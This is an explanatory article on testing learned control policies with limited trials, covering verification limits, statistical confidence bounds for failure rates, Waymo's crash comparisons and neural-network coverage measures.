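# Testing a learned policy on a limited budget: coverage, choice of tests, and what a finite sample can show

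## What is a learned policy, and why can it not be tested exhaustively?

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that a computer has worked out from data or trial and error, rather than one a programmer wrote by hand. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose numerical settings, called weights, are determined by training. Learned policies drive cars in simulators, keep legged robots on their feet, fly drones and act as software agents. Before such a policy goes into real use, someone has to find out how often it fails. No one can test it in every situation it may meet, because a real robot can complete only a limited number of trials in a week, and simulated trials also take time and computing power.

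### Policies, episodes and failures

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving rewards. A *state* is the situation at one moment, limited to what matters for the task. For a robot on a grid, the state might be its square and the direction it faces. An *action* is something the system can do in a given state, such as turning left or moving forward. The *policy* assigns an action to every state. Each test is one *episode*, a complete run from a starting situation to an end. For a car, an episode might last from when it sets off until it arrives, crashes or runs out of time.

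A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical description of such a task. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution of starting states, and a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. In the paper's smallest example, a robot must cross a grid to a green square without touching lava, and the tiles around the lava are slippery. A robot that tries to move forward on a slippery tile reaches the intended tile with probability 3/9 and otherwise slips onto a different one. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain and the robot moves from state to state by chance alone, so it has a definite probability of ending in the lava from each starting state.

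The tester decides what counts as a *failure*, so a failure rate means little without the tester's definition. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, and counted a failure whenever its head dropped below a fixed height. For their simulated car, a failure was any collision with a wall. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, count a driving test as a crash if the car collides or does not reach its destination within 200 steps, so their crash count can include cars that were only slow.

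The *operational distribution* describes how often each situation occurs in the policy's real use: a delivery robot may meet a wet floor in one run out of 500, say. The *failure probability*, p, is the chance that an episode drawn from this distribution ends in a failure. Uesato and colleagues write it as

p = E[c(X, Z)],

where X is the starting situation, Z stands for all the chance events during the run, c equals 1 if the episode fails and 0 if it does not, and E denotes the average over both. A tester can choose X but neither sees nor controls Z. The formula also makes plain that p belongs to a policy and a distribution together. The same driving policy may have one failure probability in a dry town and a much higher one in a snowy town. For the same reason the 7.2% failure rate that Kang and colleagues give for their driving policy, which refers to randomly generated simulator settings,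 is not its failure probability on any actual road.

### Counting the situations

On small tasks, a tester can check the policy's action in every state. The lava grid, with 7 × 7 squares and four directions to face, has 196 states. A drone task in the same work has 25,517, still a modest number for a simulator. The largest example, the Atari game Skiing, has about 2.2 million, which combine the skier's position on the slope with eight tilts of the skis and six speeds. At one second per episode, running one episode from each of these states would take about 25 days.

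A driving policy has too many possible tests to run them all. Kang and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator in which one test is a list of 66 numbers that set the route, the weather, the initial state of the car and the positions of the other vehicles. If each number can take only ten values, there are 10^66 combinations, and a computer running a billion tests per second would need about 3 × 10^49 years to finish. Each added number multiplies the total, so even with two values per number there are about 7 × 10^19 combinations, which would take more than two million years at a million tests per second.

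Many of these combinations describe impossible scenes, and Kang and colleagues consider it impractical to check whether each one is feasible. Even if only one combination in 10^30 were feasible, 10^36 would remain. The 66 numbers also describe only the opening scene, before the traffic has moved. A policy that steers by camera has even more possible inputs. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels, which is too small to drive by, has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are roughly 10^7,398 possible pictures of that size.

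### Why a pass says so little

Engineers can test a bridge with a few well-chosen loads, because a bridge that carries ten tonnes will also carry nine. Test results for a neural network don't reliably carry over to untested inputs in this way, even very similar ones. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) cite the discovery by Szegedy and colleagues that a barely perceptible change to a picture can make a well-trained network misclassify it.

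Recent measurements show how common this is, even in networks trained to prevent it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. The network labelled 83.5% of 10,000 test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, the label was proved to stay correct under every change of at most 2/255 of the brightness range per colour value. Another 6.6% were still undecided when time ran out. So for at least about 11% of the pictures, the network labelled the original correctly but mislabelled some nearly identical picture. These results are for an image classifier, not a policy, and a policy can take a wrong action without failing. But a wrong action also changes the next state, so two episodes that start almost alike can end up in very different states.

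Testers often assume that a policy treats similar situations alike, because they can then run far fewer tests. Pranger and colleagues make this assumption when they group the skiing states and test a fifth of each group, and they warn that it can leave unsafe behaviour unnoticed.

Conventional programs consist largely of branches ("if the door is open, stop the motor"), and a tester can list them and make sure that some test runs through each. A neural network has no comparable list. Every input passes through the same layers of arithmetic, and the distinction between a pedestrian and a shadow is somewhere in the weights, not in an identifiable line of code. The nearest equivalent to a branch is a unit that switches between "on" and "off", such as the widely used ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network that gives turn advice to aircraft, one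 of the standard networks in the verification competition, has 300 such units. In principle, they allow 2^300 on–off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Most of these patterns may never occur, but the rest would still be too many to test one by one.

The outcome of a run can also depend on chance. If a policy fails once in 100 runs from a certain starting situation, a single test from there has a 99% chance of missing the problem. On the lava grid, a robot may cross the slippery tiles safely on one run and slip on the next, with the same policy and the same start. So even one successful run from every possible starting situation would not show that the policy is safe. The tester needs repeated runs from each one, or a model from which to calculate the probability of failure.

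### What formal verification proves instead

Formal verification seeks a mathematical proof about a whole set of inputs instead of testing them one at a time. The user specifies the set, such as every picture within a small distance of a given one, and a property that the output must have. A program called a verifier then proves that the property holds for the whole set, finds a counterexample (a specific input that breaks the property), or runs out of time without an answer.

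The leading verifiers work by calculating bounds, as in this toy case. The input x lies between 1 and 2, one unit computes 2x, the output is 2x − x, and the property to prove is that the output never falls below 0.5. Since 2x lies between 2 and 4 and x lies between 1 and 2, the calculated bounds on the output are 0 and 3, which are too loose to prove the property. The true output is x, which never falls below 1, but the calculation does not account for both terms depending on the same x. Splitting the input range tightens the bounds. For x from 1 to 1.5 the lower bound is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and for x from 1.5 to 2 it is 3 − 2 = 1. These two calculations prove the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

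Real verifiers use much tighter bounds, but they also split the problem into pieces, and the number of pieces can grow very large. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifying neural networks is NP-complete, so every known method may, in the worst case, need time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

Tools for verifying networks in isolation have nevertheless become strong. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams and 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. In its main track, the best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million weights.

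The problems for the large classifier concern small changes to a given picture, in some cases to a single pixel. The same competition includes control tasks in which a safety property must hold over the entire state space, which is closer to what a guarantee for a policy requires. The networks in those tasks have 1,000 to 4,000 weights, and the tasks have two to six state variables. The 94% score was also achieved under time limits, on problems that the participants helped to select by vote. For the problems on classifying pictures with vision transformers, a more recent type of image network, the proposers deliberately kept the networks small, at 68,000 to 76,000 weights. Size alone does not determine the difficulty, however. In the picture-sorting experiment, a wider version of the network was less than two percentage points more accurate, but the number of undecided pictures more than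 doubled, from 658 to 1,433.

A policy also has to work in a closed loop, where each action changes the state and the new state becomes the next input. A verifier must track the whole set of possible states through many rounds of this, and any looseness in the bounds carries over into the next round. Sasaki and colleagues describe how four tools performed on 12 such problems in 2026. The controllers had at most a thousand units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. In one of the hardest problems that any tool solved, a four-rotor drone with 12 state variables had to climb to a set height and be there after five seconds. One tool proved this in 33 seconds. Another had to split the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. A third found a proof only after the range of each starting value was made a hundred times narrower. No tool solved a spacecraft docking problem that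 had also gone unsolved the year before. The tools that took part in both years solved almost the same problems each time.

The quadrotor's controller has roughly 9,000 weights. The policies that Kang and colleagues tested have between 134,000 and 1.5 million, and they are small by the standards of current machine learning. Size makes proof harder, but a closed-loop proof also needs equations for everything that moves, and it holds only for those equations. Engineers can write them for a rigid drone in still air, but they have nothing comparable for a warehouse aisle with people in it. Where a complete model of a small environment exists, a tester can query the policy in selected states and calculate the rest, as Pranger and colleagues do. In most other cases, the tester can only run the policy a limited number of times and reason from the results.

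### A warehouse robot with 1,000 trials

The following example is invented. A company has trained a policy that drives a robot from the shelves to the packing tables. One episode is one delivery, and a failure is any collision. The company can pay for 1,000 real trials. In normal operation 99% of deliveries are ordinary, and these end in a collision once in 1,000,000. The other 1% pass a crowded junction, and these end in a collision once in 100. The failure probability is therefore

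p = 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00010099,

or about 1 in 10,000. The tester knows neither p nor the two rates behind it.

| Kind of delivery | Share of all deliveries | Failure probability | Expected number in 1,000 random trials | Expected failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 990 | 0.001 |
| Through the junction | 1% | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| All | 100% | about 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.101 |

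A fleet that made 10,000 deliveries a day would have about one collision a day, and 99% of its collisions would happen at the junction.

How the tester should use the 1,000 trials depends on their purpose. If the aim is to find failures for engineers to study and repair, the trials need not resemble everyday traffic. A thousand trials through the junction would produce about ten collisions, while a thousand random deliveries would most likely produce none.

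Estimating how often failures occur is a separate problem, for which Uesato and colleagues ask for an estimate that is, with high probability, within a chosen factor of the true p. Counting failures in 1,000 random warehouse deliveries cannot provide this, because the estimate will be either zero or at least 1 in 1,000, which is already ten times too high. The trials at the junction would give a rate of about 1 in 100, which is a hundred times too high for deliveries in general, unless the tester corrects for how rarely a delivery passes there.

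A manager deciding whether to let the robot work among staff may care less about the exact failure rate than about an upper limit on it. Bounding the failure probability means finding such a limit, usually a confidence bound, which is computed from the test results by a procedure that errs at most a stated share of the time, such as 5%. The limit may be well above the true rate and still be good enough for the decision. But it has to hold for all deliveries, and the trials that are best for finding failures are of little use for establishing that. Suppose ordinary deliveries failed once in 1,000 instead of once in 1,000,000. Then p would be 0.00109, almost eleven times as high, but 1,000 trials at the junction would not reveal the increase.

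## What does a series of tests without a failure show?

Suppose the warehouse company uses all 1,000 trials for random deliveries and the robot never collides. The tester can then calculate an upper limit on the failure probability from the number of trials alone.

### The rule of three

If the tests are independent, a policy that fails each one with probability p passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A policy that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row but only a 5% chance of passing 300. So 300 passes in a row are good evidence that the policy fails less than 1% of the time.

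The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which an unbroken run of n passes would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

The limit can still be calculated if a test fails, but it is higher. With large n, the numerator rises from 3.0 to about 4.7 after one failure and about 6.3 after two.

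| Number of tests | 3/n | Exact 95% limit, no failure | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.299% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 3.0 in a million | 4.7 in a million | 6.3 in a million |

The warehouse robot has a true failure probability of about 1 in 10,000, so it has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 random deliveries without a collision. If it does, the tester can conclude only that p is below 0.3%, which is about 30 times the true rate. At that limit, a fleet making 10,000 deliveries a day would average about 30 collisions a day, compared with about one at the true rate.

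The same record does little to rule out a much worse robot. A robot that failed on average once in 1,000 ordinary deliveries would still have about a one-in-three chance of completing the 1,000 trials without a collision.

To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 deliveries without a collision. This robot would almost certainly not manage that, because it averages three collisions in that many deliveries. To have a 90% chance of finishing without a collision, a robot would need a failure probability of about 1 in 284,000, which is 28 times lower than the limit the company wants to demonstrate. A test plan that requires a failure-free run is therefore likely to succeed only if the policy is far better than the requirement.

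### What 95% confidence means

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives the standard reading of a 95% confidence limit when no test has failed. If the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. The 5% therefore bounds how often the procedure gives a limit that is too low. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

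The difference can be large. If a company builds 1,000 different robots, all with a failure probability of 0.4%, and gives each one 1,000 trials, about 18 of them will have no collision. For each of those 18, the tester will announce that p is below 0.3%, which is false. The rest will have at least one collision, so their limits will be 0.47% or higher, which is correct. The procedure gives a false limit for only 1.8% of all the robots, well within the 5% allowed, but for every robot without a collision.

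The probability that a limit is true therefore depends on the kind of policies the company tends to build, and the tester cannot learn this from the trials of one robot. The limit also assumes that the trials are independent draws from the operational distribution and that the tester fixed their number in advance.

### Exact bounds for small samples

When some tests fail, the tester can use the bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For k failures in n tests, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

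Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05, summed over i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. With k = 0 this reduces to the formula for a failure-free run. Statisticians call the bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself. The common alternative, an estimate plus or minus a margin from a bell curve, breaks down where testers of good policies need it most, since after no failures it gives zero plus or minus zero.

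The Clopper–Pearson bound is often more cautious than it has to be, because failures come in whole numbers. Suppose a policy that fails 9% of the time is tested 50 times. One failure gives an upper limit of 9.1%, which is above the true rate, so the limit is too low only if there are no failures, which has a probability of 0.9%. The tester accepted a 5% risk of error, but the actual risk is less than a fifth of that, and the limit is looser as a result.

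Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, revive a little-used bound that removes this waste. The tester draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and adds it to the number of successes, so that the result can take any value instead of only whole ones. For a failure-free run, their formula puts the upper limit on the failure probability at

1 − (0.05/(1 − u))^(1/n).

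Setting u to 0 gives the Clopper–Pearson limit of about 3/n. With u = 0.5 the limit is about 2.3/n, and the average over all values of u is about 2/n. No other bound with the same confidence lies closer to the truth on average. The drawback is that two testers with identical results can publish different limits. In one out of 20 failure-free runs, u is above 0.95 and the limit is zero, although no number of passes can show that a policy never fails. A company that has to defend a particular limit to a regulator may well prefer the Clopper–Pearson bound.

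The method is meant for small samples, which have been common in robotics. Vincent and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers often judged robot policies on fewer than 50 runs. Even 50 runs without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 5.8%, and most robot policies of this kind fail at least once in 50 runs.

Vincent and colleagues first checked the bound in simulation, on five handling tasks in which they had changed the colour of an object or the background. For each task they computed 100 lower limits on the success rate, each from 40 runs, and compared them with the rate over 1,000 further runs. Between 90 and 97 of the 100 limits held, depending on the task. On average they were 8 to 12 percentage points below the true success rate, which is about the precision that 40 runs can give.

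They then tested a real robot that had learned from human demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With other objects on the table, none of them red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 runs, and the 95% lower limit on its success rate was 64.1%. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the lower limit was 3.5%. A user who needs 60% success could accept the robot for the first setting and reject it for the second. Fifty runs in each setting were ample for that decision because the requirement was modest and the two success rates were far apart.

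### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Aircraft controls and similar systems have much stricter requirements. Engineers have traditionally asked for a failure probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. In the early 1990s, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test whether a system meets this requirement, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

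A failure probability of 1 in a billion for a ten-hour flight means one failure in about 10 billion hours. A single test unit would take 1.14 million years, on average, to fail once. Ten thousand units running in parallel would take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that such systems are rarely cheap enough to test more than ten. Even then, an estimate of the failure rate from a single failure would have a very large statistical error. By the rule of three, showing this failure rate with 95% confidence takes 30 billion hours without a failure.

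Extrapolating from earlier repairs is unlikely to shorten this testing enough to make it practical. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the failure rate as it falls with each repair, and predicts the rate after the latest one. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on about 1 in 1,300 after the sixth. If that trend continued, it would reach the required rate after 23 repairs. But each remaining fault causes failures more rarely than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates also assume that the curve holds far beyond the data, which nobody could check.

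Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly, which need less testing time. A system that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need 1.3 years of testing. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, and a driving policy also has to react continually, so neither benefits. The tester must also check whether each output was right, which can take longer than producing it.

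Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after surveying a wider range of evidence. Besides testing and growth models, they considered mathematical models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these can support a stronger claim than any one of them alone, but in their view that claim still falls well short of the highest requirements. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing of software at the most demanding safety level, while another part acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

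These arguments concern what testers can demonstrate. A flight computer may in fact fail less than once in 10 billion hours, but nobody could find that out by testing it before it went into service.

### How many miles must a car drive?

Driving is a less extreme case. Suppose that human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a round figure close to the American average. At 30 miles an hour, that is one in 3.3 million hours, which is moderate reliability on Butler and Finelli's scale. Kalra and Paddock applied the classical calculation to self-driving cars in a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. At the rate supposed here, the rule of three gives 300 million miles without a fatal crash as the distance needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a self-driving car is no worse than human drivers.

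A car that has fatal crashes needs many more test miles to show that it is safer than human drivers. Suppose its true fatal crash rate is 20% below the human one. Over 7 billion miles, human drivers would have 70 fatal crashes and the car, on average, 56. The 95% upper limit calculated from 56 crashes is just under 70, so 7 billion miles of testing would have only about a 50% chance of demonstrating an advantage that would save many lives.

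Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven a distance that these calculations once made seem impractical. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. Some of the counts here are approximate because they are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

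| Kind of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | Yes |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | Yes |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | Yes |
| Airbag deployed, secondary crash | 30 | 19 | No |
| Airbag deployed, head-on crash | 13 | 9 | No |

Waymo can also show significant reductions in injury crashes with pedestrians (93%), cyclists (86%) and motorcyclists (82%). Head-on crashes are too rare to support a conclusion. If Waymo's cars had them at the same rate as human drivers, there would still be about a one-in-six chance of seeing nine or fewer.

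Deaths are even rarer, and Waymo counts them together with serious injuries. At 220.6 million miles, it explained that it had not driven enough to report fatal crashes separately. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, a French news report of September 2026, the same was true at 271 million. The rule of three shows why. At one fatal crash per 100 million miles, human drivers would average 2.7 over Waymo's distance, and a car no safer than they are would have none almost 7% of the time. Even a record with no fatal crashes would therefore narrowly miss the 5% standard. The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo had driven too few miles on them.

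The comparison depends on how accurately Waymo has estimated the human crash rate. Many crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this in its injury figures but not in those for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of American car insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the rate of crashes serious enough for a police report 68% below the human rate. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% above the human rate.

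Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software. This is reasonable for judging the effect of the service as a whole, but it gives no separate limit for the current version, and splitting the miles by version would leave too few for most comparisons. The miles also come from commercial service, so they could not have helped anyone decide whether to put the first cars on the road. Waymo relies on a separate safety review for that decision.

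### Adding what the tester already believes

A confidence bound uses only the test record, but an engineer usually knows more. The robot may be a small revision of one that has worked for years, or it may have passed a long series of simulated trials. *Bayesian inference* uses such knowledge. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the tester treats the failure rate p as a random quantity with a *prior distribution*, which describes how plausible each value is before the tests. The test results turn this into a *posterior distribution*, which gives the probability that p is below a given limit. People often misread a confidence bound as a statement of this probability.

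The result depends on the prior. A seemingly neutral choice is the flat prior, under which every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n passes and no failure, the posterior density is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, and the probability that the next m tests also pass is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

For m = n this is barely more than one half. After 1,000 deliveries without a collision, a tester with a flat prior gives the robot about an even chance of completing another 1,000 without one, when its real chance is 90%. The posterior's 95% limit is 0.299%, practically the same as the classical one, so the flat prior saves no testing. It also isn't neutral, because before any test it gives even odds that the robot collides on more than half of its deliveries.

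A more optimistic prior would give a better result, but the tester has to justify it. Few engineers can honestly specify a whole distribution, though they may be able to defend a single statement about the failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* gives the example of someone who is 80% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and conservative Bayesian inference reports the least favourable conclusion that any of them leads to. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) gave an early formal treatment of such claims in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, on the grounds that expert judgement will remain part of safety arguments and should be handled explicitly.

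The 80% statement can be applied to the warehouse robot. The tester wants to claim that p is below 0.3%, and the robot has passed n trials without a collision. The worst prior places the whole 80% at exactly 0.1%, the highest value that the belief allows, because a run of passes supports that value least. It places the other 20% just above 0.3%, where the claim is false but a run of passes is still as likely as possible. The probability that the claim is true is then

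0.8 × 0.999^n / (0.8 × 0.999^n + 0.2 × 0.997^n).

Before any trials this equals 80%. It reaches 95% after 778 trials and 96.7% after 1,000. The classical bound requires 998 trials for the same limit, so using the engineer's belief reduces the testing by about a fifth.

| Prior confidence that p is below 0.1% | Failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence that p is below 0.3% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,470 |
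| 80% | 778 |
| 90% | 373 |
| 94% | 97 |
| Classical bound, no prior | 998 |

The conservative method requires more trials than the classical one unless the tester's prior confidence is above about 72%. Beyond that point the savings grow quickly, but most of the final confidence then comes from the prior and little from the trials.

The choice of claim also matters. If the tester wanted to show that p is below 0.1%, the same limit that the engineer's belief refers to, no number of trials would raise the confidence above 80%. The worst prior would put 80% of the probability at 0.1% and 20% just above it, and two values can be too close for any test results to distinguish. To get higher confidence, the engineer would have to specify more about the prior.

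Early applications of the method concerned systems such as nuclear reactor protection, where a single failure is unacceptable and the test record contains none. Some of that software is simple enough that it could plausibly be free of faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that nobody can expect this of self-driving software, which relies on imperfect machine learning, so the method has to cope with failures in the record. With the 80% belief, one collision reduces the conservative confidence in the claim to zero. The least favourable prior puts the 80% at a failure probability of exactly zero, which the collision rules out, so only the unfavourable 20% is left. The engineer can prevent this only by also committing to a lowest plausible value of p.

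*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which sets out how developers can structure a written argument that a system is safe, concludes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the test driving required for road vehicles to a feasible distance. If engineers are 90% confident that a car's rate of fatal crashes is less than a tenth of the human rate, the conservative calculation requires about 83 million miles without a fatal crash instead of 300 million. But they would have to justify that 90% with evidence other than the test miles, and a critic who is only 70% confident would require more than 230 million miles.

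For a system that must be as reliable as flight controls, even a very strong prior isn't enough. Suppose engineers were 94% sure, before any test, that their system would practically never fail. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10 billion hours, they would still have to run one unit for about 220,000 years without a failure.

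## What does it mean for tests to cover a policy?

A tester calculates a confidence bound from the number of tests and the number of failures. Nothing else about the tests enters the calculation, so it makes no difference which aisles the robot took or whether anyone crossed its path. *Test coverage* measures how much ground the tests went over, as a fraction of a stated set of items:

test coverage = items that the tests have exercised / all items in the set.

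For ordinary programs, coverage is usually the share of lines of code or branches that the tests run. If the tests run 800 of a program's 1,000 branches, branch coverage is 80%, and the tests cannot have revealed a fault in one of the other 200. A neural network has no such list of branches, so researchers have proposed other sets of items to count.

### Neurons

The oldest proposal, which Pei and colleagues made in 2017, counts the network's neurons, its individual units of arithmetic. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test:

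neuron coverage = neurons with an output above t on at least one test / all neurons.

The tester rescales the outputs in each layer to run from 0 to 1, then chooses the threshold t. This choice can change coverage a great deal. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of a network with six neurons. Four have outputs above 0, but only one has an output above 0.75, so coverage is 67% when t is 0 and 17% when t is 0.75.

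Later criteria divide each neuron's output more finely. For *k-multisection coverage*, the tester records the range of each neuron's output on the training data, splits that range into k equal sections, and counts how many the tests reach, out of k times the number of neurons. *Boundary coverage* counts how many of the regions above and below the training range the tests reach, out of two for each neuron. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports several of these figures for one picture classifier and one set of 10,000 test pictures.

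| Items counted | Coverage by the same 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|
| Neurons with an output above 0 | 100% |
| Neurons with an output above 0.5 | 99.2% |
| Neurons with an output above 0.75 | 14.0% |
| Sections of the training range, 10 per neuron | 98.8% |
| Sections of the training range, 1,000 per neuron | 71.2% |
| Regions outside the training range | 5.6% |

The network mislabelled 31% of these pictures, and no figure in the table depends on that.

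Neuron coverage is also a much weaker requirement than branch coverage. As Usman and colleagues point out, almost every test exercises almost every neuron, and the network's behaviour changes because their outputs take different values. In the aircraft network with 300 on–off units, two tests might be enough to switch on every unit at least once, but they would cover only two of the roughly 2 × 10^90 on–off patterns.

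Kim and colleagues proposed *surprise coverage* in 2019. The tester compares the neurons' outputs on a test input with their outputs on the training data, and expresses the difference as a single number, the input's surprise. The tester then divides the range from lowest to highest surprise into equal sections, and coverage is the share of sections that contain at least one test input. A test set scores well if it ranges from familiar inputs to very unfamiliar ones.

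### States and actions

A tester who cannot see inside the network can count states instead. On the lava grid, tests that pass through 49 of the 196 states have a state coverage of 25%. If the state consists of continuous quantities, such as speed and angle, the tester first has to divide the range of each one into sections. Dividing each of a drone's 12 state variables into ten sections gives 10^12 cells. A thousand episodes of 1,000 steps each could visit at most a million of them, or 0.0001%.

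To get a usable figure, *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kusari, 2020) compresses the states into a two-dimensional map on which similar states lie close together. Kusari then lays a grid over the map and calculates the fraction of cells that are occupied. The paper calls this fraction a pseudo-coverage, because higher is better but 100% would not mean that the tests were complete. The grid's limits come from the states visited so far, so a robot that had only driven in one aisle could score highly on a map of just that aisle.

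State–action coverage is the number of different state–action pairs in the tests divided by the number of possible pairs. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, attributes this criterion to Shi and colleagues, who take the possible pairs from the ranges explored in training. If the lava robot has three actions, its 196 states give 588 pairs. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state can produce only 196 of them, so its coverage cannot exceed a third. The other pairs contain actions the policy does not take in those states, so a low figure is not a sign of poor testing.

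### Combinations of scenario parameters

Kang and colleagues' 2026 evaluation of fuzzers (programs that generate tests by altering earlier ones) used driving tests with 66 parameters. Suppose again that each can take ten values. Combinatorial testing requires the tests to include every combination of values for every pair of parameters, or every set of three, rather than every combination for all 66.

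There are 66 × 65 / 2 = 2,145 ways to choose two of the 66 ten-valued parameters, and each choice allows 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of values, for a total of 214,500 value pairs. Each test sets all 66 parameters, so it covers 2,145 value pairs. Covering all of them therefore takes at least 214,500 / 2,145 = 100 tests. The minimum is somewhat higher, because 100 tests would be enough only if no value pair were repeated, which is impossible with more than 11 ten-valued parameters.

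| Values combined | Combinations | Covered by one test | Fewest tests that could cover all | Expected coverage by 1,000 random settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 214,500 | 2,145 | 100 | 99.996% |
| 3 | 45.8 million | 45,760 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 4 | 7.2 billion | 720,720 | 10,000 | 9.5% |

In the last column, the tester draws every value at random with equal probability. A thousand such tests miss only about nine of the 214,500 pairs, so a tester with that budget hardly needs a special method to cover pairs.

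Pairwise tests can still miss a failure that needs three particular values together. Suppose the car crashes only when heavy rain, a low sun and a lorry pulling out coincide. A pairwise suite must include each pair of these conditions in some test, but it need not include all three in the same test. A suite of 200 tests that covered every pair would include at most a fifth of the triples. Covering every triple raises the minimum number of tests tenfold and can still miss failures that need four values. The count also gives every combination equal weight, however common or dangerous it is.

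### Distinct behaviours

Two tests with very different starting settings can lead the car to do the same thing, so some researchers count distinct behaviours instead of settings. Because nobody knows how many behaviours a policy has, the tester can count new ones but cannot say what fraction of the total they make up.

MDPFuzz, a fuzzer for policies that Pang and colleagues presented in 2022, decides whether a run is new by how unusual its sequence of states is. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, give the measure for a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on as

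d = p(s₀) × Π p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ), multiplied over all steps t.

Here p is a probability density that the fuzzer estimates from earlier runs and keeps updating. Each fraction measures how usual it is for the state sₜ₊₁ to follow sₜ. If d is below a threshold (Pang and colleagues used 0.01), the run counts as new behaviour. Calculating d takes a lot of computation, because a run of 200 states requires 401 density evaluations.

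### Do tests with more coverage find more failures?

Coverage would be a good guide for testing if test sets with higher coverage revealed more failures. Most research on this question is about classifiers, and most of the failures in that research are *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to fool the network.

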